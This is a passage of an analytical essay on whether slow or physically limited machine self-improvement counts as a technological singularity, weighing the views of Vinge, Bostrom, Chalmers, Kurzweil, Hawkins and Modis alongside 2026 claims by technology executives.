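The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly separated three ideas in the word "singularity" in *Singularity and Predictability*, his contribution to the 1998 exchange: Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell which were part of the definition. He asked what Vinge would say if the first two came true but the future turned out to be predictable. Vinge could say that there had been no singularity, or that he had been mistaken about its nature. The slow case raises a similar question, because Superintelligence is true, Verticality is false and Unpredictability is in doubt.

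Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had made Unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity. It is a very strong claim, because it means that we know little about the world after the singularity and can't know more. If it were true, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell what effect present actions would have.

He predicted that a superintelligence would probably start to colonize space, with its settlements spreading in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning should explain some of their behaviour. He also proposed a "track hypothesis", in which the future has a fairly small number of tracks, each with its own destination. People will create the first superintelligence, so they may be able to choose its values,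 and an advanced enough machine will arrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out where each would lead.

The track hypothesis resembles Maxwell's rock on a watershed. We may know both valleys well and still not know which one the rock will roll into. Bostrom also admitted that knowing the goal might not reveal the result. If a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe, it would be hard to compute which physical structure would produce the most, and people might never understand what living in that future would be like. He thought people could still predict a good deal of the machine's behaviour.

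Bostrom's list of values also depends on the builders succeeding. He recognized that a serious mistake could give the machine values that nobody intended, and the list might not include those. Even so, his argument shows that Vinge's third step proves less than it seems to, because people may be able to predict where a mind's reasoning will lead even if they can't follow it.

Hanson questioned the third step. Vinge had compared humans facing superhumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can use language and theory to understand many kinds of minds, including some more capable than their own. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than an opaque wall. Vinge said he had no decisive counterargument. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or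 ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, and the rest of its mind would supply it with extraordinarily good intuition.

### Predicting moves, winners and the shape of the game

Chess shows how one forecast can fail while another succeeds. Chess players have ratings, and in the standard formula a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

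1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. With a gap of 800, it should score about 99.

Even if the weaker player could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, and the guesses were independent, the chance of foreseeing all the moves in a 40-move game would be one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. The weaker player can be nearly certain of losing but have little idea how. Study could not fully remove this difficulty, because a player who could always foresee the stronger player's moves could play them too, and would no longer be weaker.

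A superintelligence's actions are like the moves in a chess game. The strong event-horizon claim is most convincing for actions, although even in chess some moves are obvious because the alternatives lose at once.

An *outcome* is what the actions lead to, like winning. The formula implies that the outcome becomes easier to predict as the gap in ability grows, but it assumes that both players want to win. If the stronger player might secretly be trying to lose, its skill makes the result harder to predict, because it could probably bring about either one. In the same way, a machine's great intelligence makes the outcome more predictable mainly to someone who knows its goals, and a superintelligence's goals, unlike a chess player's, aren't given by the rules of a game.

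There are also facts about the shape of the future that don't depend on anyone's goals. In chess, the number of pieces on the board never increases, and under tournament rules every game eventually ends. A person can know both facts without knowing who is playing. Bostrom's sphere is, at least in part, a claim about shape. It assumes that superintelligences will want to spread, but the speed of light limits how fast the sphere can grow, regardless of what they want.

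Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, thought even insects make some successful predictions about us. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it benefits from avoiding large animals, including people. Lice, fleas and ants have done well living alongside humans. He concluded that people might predict the behaviour of superhuman minds in simple respects without coming close to understanding them. Such predictions could still miss serious dangers, just as a butterfly's instincts don't prepare it for insecticide.

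### A future with a known end point

The physical limit in the slow case looks like a serious problem for the prediction view. If physics fixes the highest level that the machine can reach, people can know before the process begins that improvement will stop, and roughly how powerful the final machine will be. They may even know more about the distant end than about the next fifty years. Bostrom has since suggested that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*.

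In the 1998 exchange, physicist Michael Nielsen made the related argument that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. It is enough to assign different probabilities to different futures, or to rule some out. Relativity, for example, gives good reason to think that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. Nielsen thought people could learn a lot about the limits of future technologies without being able to say what those technologies are.

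One of his examples also shows that a limit can be fixed but unknown. In 1982, two groups of researchers found that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, but for more than half a century nobody had noticed what followed from them. Today's physics may likewise imply limits on computers that nobody has worked out.

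Even an exactly known limit would leave most of the future open. A computer memory with n bits can be in 2^n states. If physics allowed only 300 bits, there would still be about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of the differences between those states wouldn't matter to anyone, but some would matter a great deal. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Another might devote the same matter and energy to happy lives. Both would face the same limit on computation, so the limit alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

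An observer who knew only the limit also could not predict when it would be reached, and so could not say whether it would matter to anyone now alive. The three example paths all ended at level one million, but one took about 20 years and another about 20,000.

A known end point refutes the strongest form of the prediction view, in which people can know nothing about what comes after a singularity. It does not refute Vinge's milder claim that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, because people could know where progress will end without understanding the progress itself.

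### Whether slowness changes the verdict

On the milder view, the slow case can count as a singularity because it produces superhuman minds that shape events, and the gap in understanding comes from their ability, not how quickly they acquired it. The main danger is that this view counts too many things as singularities.

Hanson pointed out that most thoughtful people already accept something like Vinge's claim over a long enough period. If our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, superhuman AI may well appear, and we can hardly picture the world it would lead to. He thought only the timing in Vinge's claim was radical. Yudkowsky used the same idea to argue for the singularity, asking whether the world in a million or a billion years would look to us as if it had gone through one, "just in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed".

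If people cannot predict where slow self-improvement will lead, it counts as a singularity on this view, but perhaps only because a billion years is a long time. A medieval farmer could not have foreseen a modern airport, yet people built it without superhuman machines. To keep the word meaningful, defenders of the prediction view should require that the superhuman minds cause the failure, not the passage of time. One way to check is to compare forecasts of the same length made before and after those minds take over. Suppose people can forecast certain things 50 years ahead with useful accuracy before the takeover. If 50-year forecasts made afterwards are much worse, prediction has broken down in the relevant sense. If they are about as good, people just can't see very far ahead, as has always been the case.

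Michael Lorrey, another participant in the email discussion, expected roughly the second result for people who improve along with their technology. He described the singularity as a horizon that people never reach, because they can see further as they become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better term for a person who became greater than human. He still preferred "singularity" because the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He observed that an embryo grows into a child gradually, but it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved its horizon.

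People who stay as they are would not become able to predict further ahead in this way, and the machines would still surpass them in the slow case, only later. But a slow transition might let them study each version of the machine before the next one arrived, learn what goals it tended to pursue, and correct mistaken forecasts while the gap was still small. Vinge told Hanson that if there was a soft takeoff, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". That advice makes sense only if a slow transition leaves people some foresight. If it leaves them enough, the slow case is no longer a singularity on this view.

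## The view that a large enough change counts at any pace

On the *size view*, a change that leaves machines far more capable than any human being is large enough to count as a singularity, whether it takes a year or ten thousand years. It would count even if a slow transition gave people enough time to study the machines, so that they might foresee where it was heading. Few people hold this view without qualification. The philosopher David Chalmers came closest in 2010, though he later wrote as if speed mattered.

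### Three senses of the word

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three ways of using the word:

- In the loose sense, technological change gets faster and faster and has unpredictable consequences.
- In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.
- In the core sense, there is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, in which machines design better machines.

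He adopted the core sense for his own paper, "whether or not" the explosion comes with ever-faster computers or goes to infinity. The slow case seems to be a singularity in this sense, whose definition includes no rate of growth, but it isn't one in the loose or strict sense.

Chalmers contrasted an intelligence explosion with a *speed explosion*, in which computers only get faster. In his example, taken from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, AIs design computers and need two years of their own thinking time to double computing speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, even if the AIs never became cleverer.

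An intelligence explosion can also happen without a speed explosion. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent but no faster. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. This takes 98 years if each design takes two years, and 4,900 years if each takes a century.

Chalmers also imagined the two explosions together, with each generation twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The 49 generations would then take just under four years, but the machines would have to finish the last design in about a fifth of a microsecond. He accepted that physics wouldn't let this continue forever. He thought speed and intelligence might both reach physical limits, and that human brains are probably far below them. Although nothing would become infinite, he considered the name "singularity" close enough. If processors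 reached their top speed before the machines ran out of better designs, the intelligence explosion could continue at a much steadier pace after the speed explosion ended.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers used three labels in his argument that an intelligence explosion will happen. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

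1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of resources, or a decision not to continue.

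Chalmers's main support for the first premise was brain emulation. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely. Only intelligent beings can ask how easily intelligence evolves, so our existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. In a later paper, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on the first paper and agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

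The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce a genius by getting better at reproduction. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning qualifies because engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers expected that even if emulation came first, fast emulated researchers would help find such a method.

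The third premise depends on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, the thesis implies that it can design something 10 per cent more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to every later machine.

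But the gains might shrink. Chalmers considered a sequence in which a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that such shrinking gains reach a limit. In the later paper, Chalmers pointed out that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, so McDermott still had to explain why that assumption was wrong.

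The same paper includes a parody of Good's argument, suggested to Chalmers by a teacher in Berkeley. If we could train a superteacher, who taught better than anyone alive, that teacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect this to happen. A process can feed back into itself without getting very far. In this case, a teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague probably can't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching than the colleague's pupils, and a human brain can learn only so much.

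Chalmers thought machine design was more promising, because small differences in ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence for the proportionality thesis, because a small advantage may be decisive for one invention, but the thesis requires a similar advantage to matter again at every step. Chalmers suspected that his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

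But the thesis only has to hold until the machines are superintelligent. Chalmers used 100 times human intelligence as an illustrative threshold for superintelligence. If each generation is at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach it. The machines may reach a physical limit after that, but they will already be superintelligent.

### Whether "explosion" brings speed back in

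The reasoning behind the core sense doesn't require suddenness, although explosions are normally sudden and the core sense might exclude the slow case for that reason. The proportionality thesis is about how much better each machine is, not how long it takes to design. Chalmers noted that his detailed argument for the third premise establishes only that there will be AI++, not that it will come "soon after". To justify that timing, he added a premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own. Anyone who rejects the added premise can still accept that superintelligence will come, perhaps after thousands of years.

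Chalmers did give time scales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. These were cautious compared with earlier predictions. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers said he wanted a prediction that was conservative but still close enough to the present to be interesting. So the time scales seem to be part of his forecast, not part of what he meant by "singularity".

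In the later paper, however, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence". Hanson had thought the conclusion of the original argument was too weak to be significant. He argued that the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade, and the continuing development of human culture would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored "the crucial temporal element". At three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might take them to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

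What the later definition excludes depends on how fast "rapid" is. If it means within decades, some growth will qualify even though its percentage rate never rises. In the earlier example with p = 1, the system grows by 10 per cent a year throughout and gets from level 1 to level 100 in 46 years, which is rapid by this standard. With p = 0.5, the percentage rate doesn't rise either, but the system takes 180 years, which is too slow.

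Hanson's objection, which resembles one he had made to Vinge, is harder for supporters of the size view to answer, because they can't appeal to how fast the change happens. But they are still making a claim that could be false. IQ scores might stop rising, and self-improving machines might stall 21 per cent above human level. Someone who says slow self-improvement will lead to superintelligence is predicting that the gains won't die out, and many people would disagree.

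### Kurzweil's billionfold change

The best-known date for the singularity, 2045, comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In questions and answers about the book, he said that machines with the full range of human intelligence would be only a precursor to the singularity. They would then redesign themselves in ever-quicker cycles, and the singularity would come when "unenhanced human intelligence" could no longer follow their progress. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

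In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computers. That is a billion times $1,000, so the computers made in one year would have about as much computing power as all human brains. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, so a year's production would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

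Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires faster than exponential growth, though his growth is often called exponential. Getting from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about 30 doublings. Kurzweil said that information technologies were doubling in power about once a year, and at that pace the billionfold improvement would arrive in the early 2060s. For it to arrive by 2045, the doublings have to come every five or six months. He did expect the annual percentage improvement to rise, and his date assumes that it will.

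AI Impacts asked why a billion should be the threshold. If machines produced in a single year could match all of humanity in the early 2030s, that would surely be a profound disruption already. Kurzweil hadn't shown that anything special happens at a billion. The figure is more useful as an upper bound. If machines ever change the world at all, they must have changed it beyond recognition by the time they reach that level.

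The writer Kevin Kelly criticized Kurzweil's arguments about exponential growth in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that the singularity isn't a discrete event. He argued that a smooth curve can still produce a singularity because its effects depend on the level it has reached, and said that infinity was "not relevant". His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, it grew from 10 million to 80 million, and he said that this growth changed the world even though the curve had the same shape.

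The Arpanet example supports the view that a large enough change counts at any pace, since the later growth mattered more even though it was no faster in percentage terms. But Kurzweil also required progress to be too fast for ordinary people to follow. In an essay on his website, he described change so rapid that it "appears to be a rupture in the fabric of human history" (Kurzweil 2020). This requirement seems to rule out slow self-improvement.

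People might struggle to follow a large amount of change each year even if it is a small percentage. After 180 years in the example with p = 0.5, the system adds as much capability each year as it had at the start, when it was at human level. Near the limit of one million, it adds 100 times that much each year, although this is growth of only 0.01 per cent. If unenhanced humans can absorb only a fixed amount of new capability each year, they eventually fail to keep up even with this machine. They may keep up easily if what matters is the percentage. Kurzweil didn't say which measure he meant, and his own forecast doesn't require a choice, since both the yearly gain and the percentage are huge.

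Kurzweil accepted that growth has limits. Each computing technology eventually stops improving, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, and researchers come under pressure to find the next one as that end approaches. Computing as a whole has a limit too. He estimated that the best possible two-pound computer could perform 10^42 calculations per second, ten million times as many as all the computers he expected to be produced in 2045 combined. He expected civilization to reach the computing limits of the solar system before the end of this century, and then to expand into the rest of the universe. He said there are limits, "but they're not very limiting". His singularity therefore runs into a physical limit, as the slow case does, and he didn't think this made the name wrong, since on his view the limit only has to be far above the level at which human life is transformed.

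### Announcements that it has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several technology executives announced that the singularity had started or was close. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the essay "The Gentle Singularity", a title that suggests a large change without a sudden break. In *AI singularity explained*, the journalist Shivam quotes the essay's phrase "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code completely autonomously.

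He was less careful on a podcast in July 2026, when he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he meant that the technology could now improve itself, which would lead to rapid progress that people might not fully control. But that is the broadcaster's explanation, and in the remarks it quotes, Altman said only that he had waited for this moment all his life and expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

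Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Musk posted much the same thing in July, and he doesn't seem to have defined the term either time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis considered the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal for the singularity.

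The payments company Stripe gave an exact date. In August 2026, its founders, Patrick and John Collison, told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. They conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked", according to TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026). Their evidence was a large increase in the rate at which people were starting companies. Kahn gives some of the company's figures:

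- The number of companies incorporated through Stripe's own service more than doubled.
- New sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the largest increase Stripe had seen.
- The median new business was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's new businesses had earned at the same stage.

The Collisons were applying a fairly undemanding growth test. The figures cover one company's customers for less than a year, and a step up in growth isn't the same as sustained acceleration. Kahn also describes a separate analysis of US Census data, which found that one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. AI tools may be making it much easier to work alone, which would be a real change in the economy but far short of machines that surpass humanity. Stripe also had an interest in making the claim, since the letter cited it as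 a reason for the company to remain private.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more detailed case in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October 2026, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans find it hard to keep up. He said convincing evidence of its beginning had appeared that year, and cited AI systems that had proposed solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, designed viruses from scratch and operated laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

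Clark's test is whether science as a whole gets faster, so he doesn't hold the size view, even though he was talking about a long process in its early stages. A machine that did all the world's research at the pace people manage today could eventually reach superintelligence without ever meeting this test. Clark quoted Vinge on both rapid progress and discarded models, so his idea is close to the one Vinge started with. His evidence is stronger for what AI can do than for how fast science is moving, because a tenfold increase in code doesn't imply a similar increase in discoveries. He acknowledged that he was helping to bring about the development he described.

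Critics rejected these announcements for different reasons. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity" (TechCentral, 2026). Supporters of the size view can agree with him, because machines might improve very quickly and then stall at human level. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, disputed the evidence. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, he answered, "No, and nor does Altman." Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

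The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he argued that people hadn't lost control, because they could still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that the promised age of abundance hadn't arrived. He also doubted that there would ever be a "single magic moment" that later generations would call the singularity. He meant this as a criticism, but the size view doesn't require such a moment. Kurzweil expected to reach the singularity through "a great many small steps".

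The size view gives a reason to distrust any announcement that a singularity has begun, because whether one has begun depends on how far the process eventually goes, and nobody can observe that at the start. The first few improvements may look the same whether the machines will stall at 21 per cent above human level or become a million times more capable.

### Self-improvement as a rival test

Some people avoid this difficulty by defining the singularity as recursive self-improvement, which observers could in principle detect as it starts. TechCentral, a South African news site, interviewed two experts who used this test and reached opposite conclusions.

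Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, said that the singularity had begun. His main reason was that the next version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would be "designed and written by" Claude, with humans supervising only "at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer science professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, agreed that self-improvement was the right thing to look for, but "would not confidently say" that we were already in the singularity. He also warned that outsiders might not recognize the threshold, because much of the evidence would be inside the companies.

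Sidley and TechCentral disagreed partly about the facts. Anthropic had disclosed that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. TechCentral pointed out that designing a successor also means deciding on its architecture, training data, evaluation and alignment, so Sidley's claim was still a forecast.

The test is also less clear than it looks. Shivam wrote that a system either is improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't, but people can hand over the work gradually. Altman's "larval" version already involved AI in making better AI, and if that is enough, we have already crossed the threshold. If humans must have no part in the work, a company could automate almost all of it and still not have crossed the threshold.

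Sidley and Rosman may not have been using the same test either. Rosman described AI systems that improve themselves "rapidly enough" for technological progress to become hard to predict, understand or control. That requires speed, and perhaps unpredictability, as well as self-improvement. The slow case passes Sidley's test as soon as the machine designs its first better successor, but it might never pass Rosman's.

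Even without a speed requirement, testing for self-improvement gives different results from testing for size:

| Process | Self-improvement alone | Chalmers's core sense (2010) | Size view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving machines stall 21% above human level | Singularity | No | No |
| People design a superintelligence without help from machines | No | No | Singularity |
| The slow case reaches one million times human level | Singularity | Singularity | Singularity |

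The core sense is the most demanding because it requires both self-improvement and a great increase in intelligence. Chalmers said in his reply that machines with greater-than-human intelligence fall short of a full singularity without a recursive process. People who care mainly about the effects on the world might find that odd, since a superintelligence that humans had designed unaided would be just as powerful.

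The first row of the table is a reason not to define a singularity by self-improvement alone. A machine that made itself 21 per cent better than a human researcher and then stopped could be very valuable, especially in millions of copies. But many researchers differ from each other by at least that much, and few people would call such an improvement a singularity. Self-improvement is more useful as a sign that a singularity may be coming.

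### How large is large enough

On the size view, the slow case is a singularity if machines get far beyond human ability before they reach the physical limit. In the example with p = 0.5, if level 100 is far enough beyond human ability, the singularity has happened after 180 years. The machine keeps improving for another 19,800 years until it reaches the limit of one million, but that doesn't affect whether the case counts as a singularity. If the limit were at level 50, there would be no singularity, however fast the machine improved.

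This also means that the process doesn't have to last the full 20,000 years. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance per century that a war, a disaster or a decision to stop ends it. The process then has a 98 per cent chance of lasting 180 years, but only about a 13 per cent chance of reaching the limit. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational: people or machines would choose not to build successors, or would prevent others from doing so. A slow process gives them more time to make that choice.

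The size view has no obvious cutoff between 21 per cent above human level and 100 times human level. Kurzweil's figure of a billion is no less arbitrary than the 100 used here. This vagueness doesn't refute the view, since Everest is a mountain even though nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as one. But the view gives a clear answer only when the physical limit is very far above human level.

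It is also unclear what has to change by a large amount. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". A machine could become a million times better at one narrow skill and have little effect on the world.

Chalmers had tried to address this by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". He needed one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If the second rises along with the first, both will explode. The programming machine doesn't have to be good at science itself, as long as it gets better at building machines that are. He left open how closely such abilities are connected. On the size view, the abilities people care about have to change by a large amount, however much the machines improve on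 other measures.

Someone might still object that a change isn't a singularity if nobody lives through it. Whether anybody does depends on how slow the improvement is. In the example with p = 0.5, a person born at the start would see the machine become 25 times as capable by the time they turned 80. If the speed constant c were a hundred times smaller, they would see an improvement of only 8 per cent, and the machine would take 18,000 years to reach level 100. Each generation would find its own world fairly stable, and only historians would see how much had changed. Defenders of the size view have to accept that this too would be a singularity. They can point out that the gap between humans and mice, which Chalmers used as his standard for superintelligence, also took millions of years to open, with no one there to notice.

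## The view that a limit means there is no singularity

Jeff Hawkins co-founded Palm Computing and Numenta, which bases computer memory on the human neocortex. He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, but he doesn't expect a singularity. In *Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity* (2008), a set of short comments in *IEEE Spectrum*, he said that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time, "and there are always limits to this". He argued that because computers can only get so big and so fast, self-improvement would bring us to the same place as ordinary progress, "a bit faster".

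His comments amount to roughly this argument:

1. A machine that improves itself needs matter, energy and time.
2. These are limited, so the improvement must end.
3. Progress without self-improvement would end in the same place, only later.
4. A singularity requires some quantity to go to infinity, or at least growth that runs away.
5. So there will be no singularity.

If a singularity requires infinity, the conclusion follows without the third premise. Hawkins took that definition from physics, where the curvature of space-time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil had already rejected the comparison in his reply to Kevin Kelly. He said the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, which outsiders have difficulty seeing past but where nothing is infinite. A limit on growth does not rule out a singularity of that kind.

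The third premise supports a different argument, which doesn't involve infinity. If ordinary engineering and self-improvement lead to the same machines, self-improvement changes only when we get them, and it is hard to see why a change in timing should count as a turning point in history.

### Three claims about limits

People who object to the singularity by pointing to limits may mean any of three things:

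- Growth must end.
- Growth will end soon.
- Growth that ends was never a singularity.

Almost everyone accepts the first claim, including Kurzweil and Chalmers. The second is a forecast, and the third is about the meaning of a word.

The third claim, that there was no singularity, doesn't follow from the first, that growth must end. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, but it is still an epidemic, and it may have killed a third of a city. To connect the two claims, Hawkins has to add that a singularity is endless by definition, and facts about energy or matter can't establish a definition. Many of the people he disagrees with don't define it that way. Yudkowsky describes Good's thesis as the claim that self-improvement could continue "to the point of vastly exceeding human intelligence", which is a finite level.

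The second claim would matter under almost any definition. If machines stopped improving slightly above human level, they would not reach superintelligence, and there would be no singularity on the size view either. But we can't infer where a limit is from the fact that it exists. Nor can we infer it from Hawkins's point about resources, because computers can improve without using more of them, as the falling energy use per operation shows. To derive a limit on intelligence from a limit on energy, he would also need to know how efficient computers and software can become.

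### Modis and the logistic curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has tried to estimate where the limit is. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential curve describing real growth is the early part of a logistic curve. Rumours can spread in this way. The number of people who hear a rumour each day depends on how many already know it and can pass it on, and on how many don't yet know it. If X is the amount of growth so far and M is the ceiling, the logistic equation is

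dX/dt = a·X·(1 − X/M)

While X is far below M, the term in brackets is close to 1, and X grows at almost exactly the constant percentage rate a. As X approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where X is half of M. The yearly gain rises until then and falls afterwards. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, although the fall is too small to notice at first. Some writers have used "singularity" to mean the inflection point, and by that definition only a process with a limit can have a singularity.

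Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated how long a logistic curve looks exponential. When the logistic curve has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by x/(1 − x). The gap is 11 per cent at 10 per cent of the ceiling, 15 per cent at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at the inflection point. He thought most people would agree that a gap of 15 per cent is significant. By that standard, growth that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least seven times the current level.

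This is only a minimum. Growth that looks exponential might have reached 13 per cent of its ceiling or a billionth of it. To get a maximum, Modis added that a process can't have a serious effect on society before it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size. He compared such a process to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat until it has grown to about a tenth of its full height. He also cited cumulative US oil production, which had reached about 7 per cent of the ceiling on his fitted curve by the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. World population was at about 8 per cent of its ceiling when, by some historians' reckoning, the population explosion began. He concluded that a technology that already matters can grow at most about 14-fold.

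If this rule held for machine intelligence, and machines began to matter at about human level, they could never reach 100, the level used earlier as a threshold for superintelligence. Modis would then have refuted the size view as well as the growth view.

But the rule is weak. A seedling is vulnerable because it is small compared with a rabbit, regardless of its eventual height. A coast redwood at a tenth of its full height is about ten metres tall, and no rabbit can eat it. Computers are also a counterexample. They were already guiding spacecraft to the Moon in the 1960s, so the rule would have allowed them at most a 14-fold improvement after that, or fewer than four doublings. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, counts 33 doublings in about fifty years of Moore's law, a roughly ten-billionfold increase. Modis could reply that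 the effect of computers wasn't yet serious enough in the 1960s. But his definition of a serious effect is subjective, as he admitted, so the rule is hard to use for prediction.

New technology can also raise a limit. US oil output fell for decades after 1970, as a logistic curve would suggest, but hydraulic fracturing has since lifted it past its old peak. Kurzweil similarly expects a new computing technology to take over from each one that levels off. Modis replied that these small S-curves lie within a larger one, which also levels off. Modis is surely right that the series can't go on for ever, but he still has to show when it ends.

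Modis was more successful in criticizing Kurzweil's extrapolations. He pointed out in 2012 that the exponential trend implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Even the executives who announced a singularity in 2026 didn't claim that 2025 had been so eventful. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reported that an exponential trend fitted to 28 milestones in the history of the universe would have produced five new ones by then. He had seen none, and expected the next two around 2033 and 2078. However, deciding what counts as a milestone takes judgment, and he counted none when millions of people were already using large language models.

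Even if Modis is right about this century, his argument doesn't cover the slow case, because he restricted it to the near future. He thought that looking several hundred years ahead was suitable only for fantasy. The idea of an intelligence explosion also doesn't depend on the trends he studied. Muehlhauser and Salamon said they were not assuming that Moore's law would continue.

### How to tell when growth will end

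Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, discusses the common reply that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid (an S-curve). He agrees, but doesn't think we can infer from this whether AI will level off before it becomes dangerous. Forecasters have often predicted a slowdown too early. For example, they repeatedly predicted that additions of solar power were about to level off, but solar power kept growing. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The next model did better than the team's curve had predicted.

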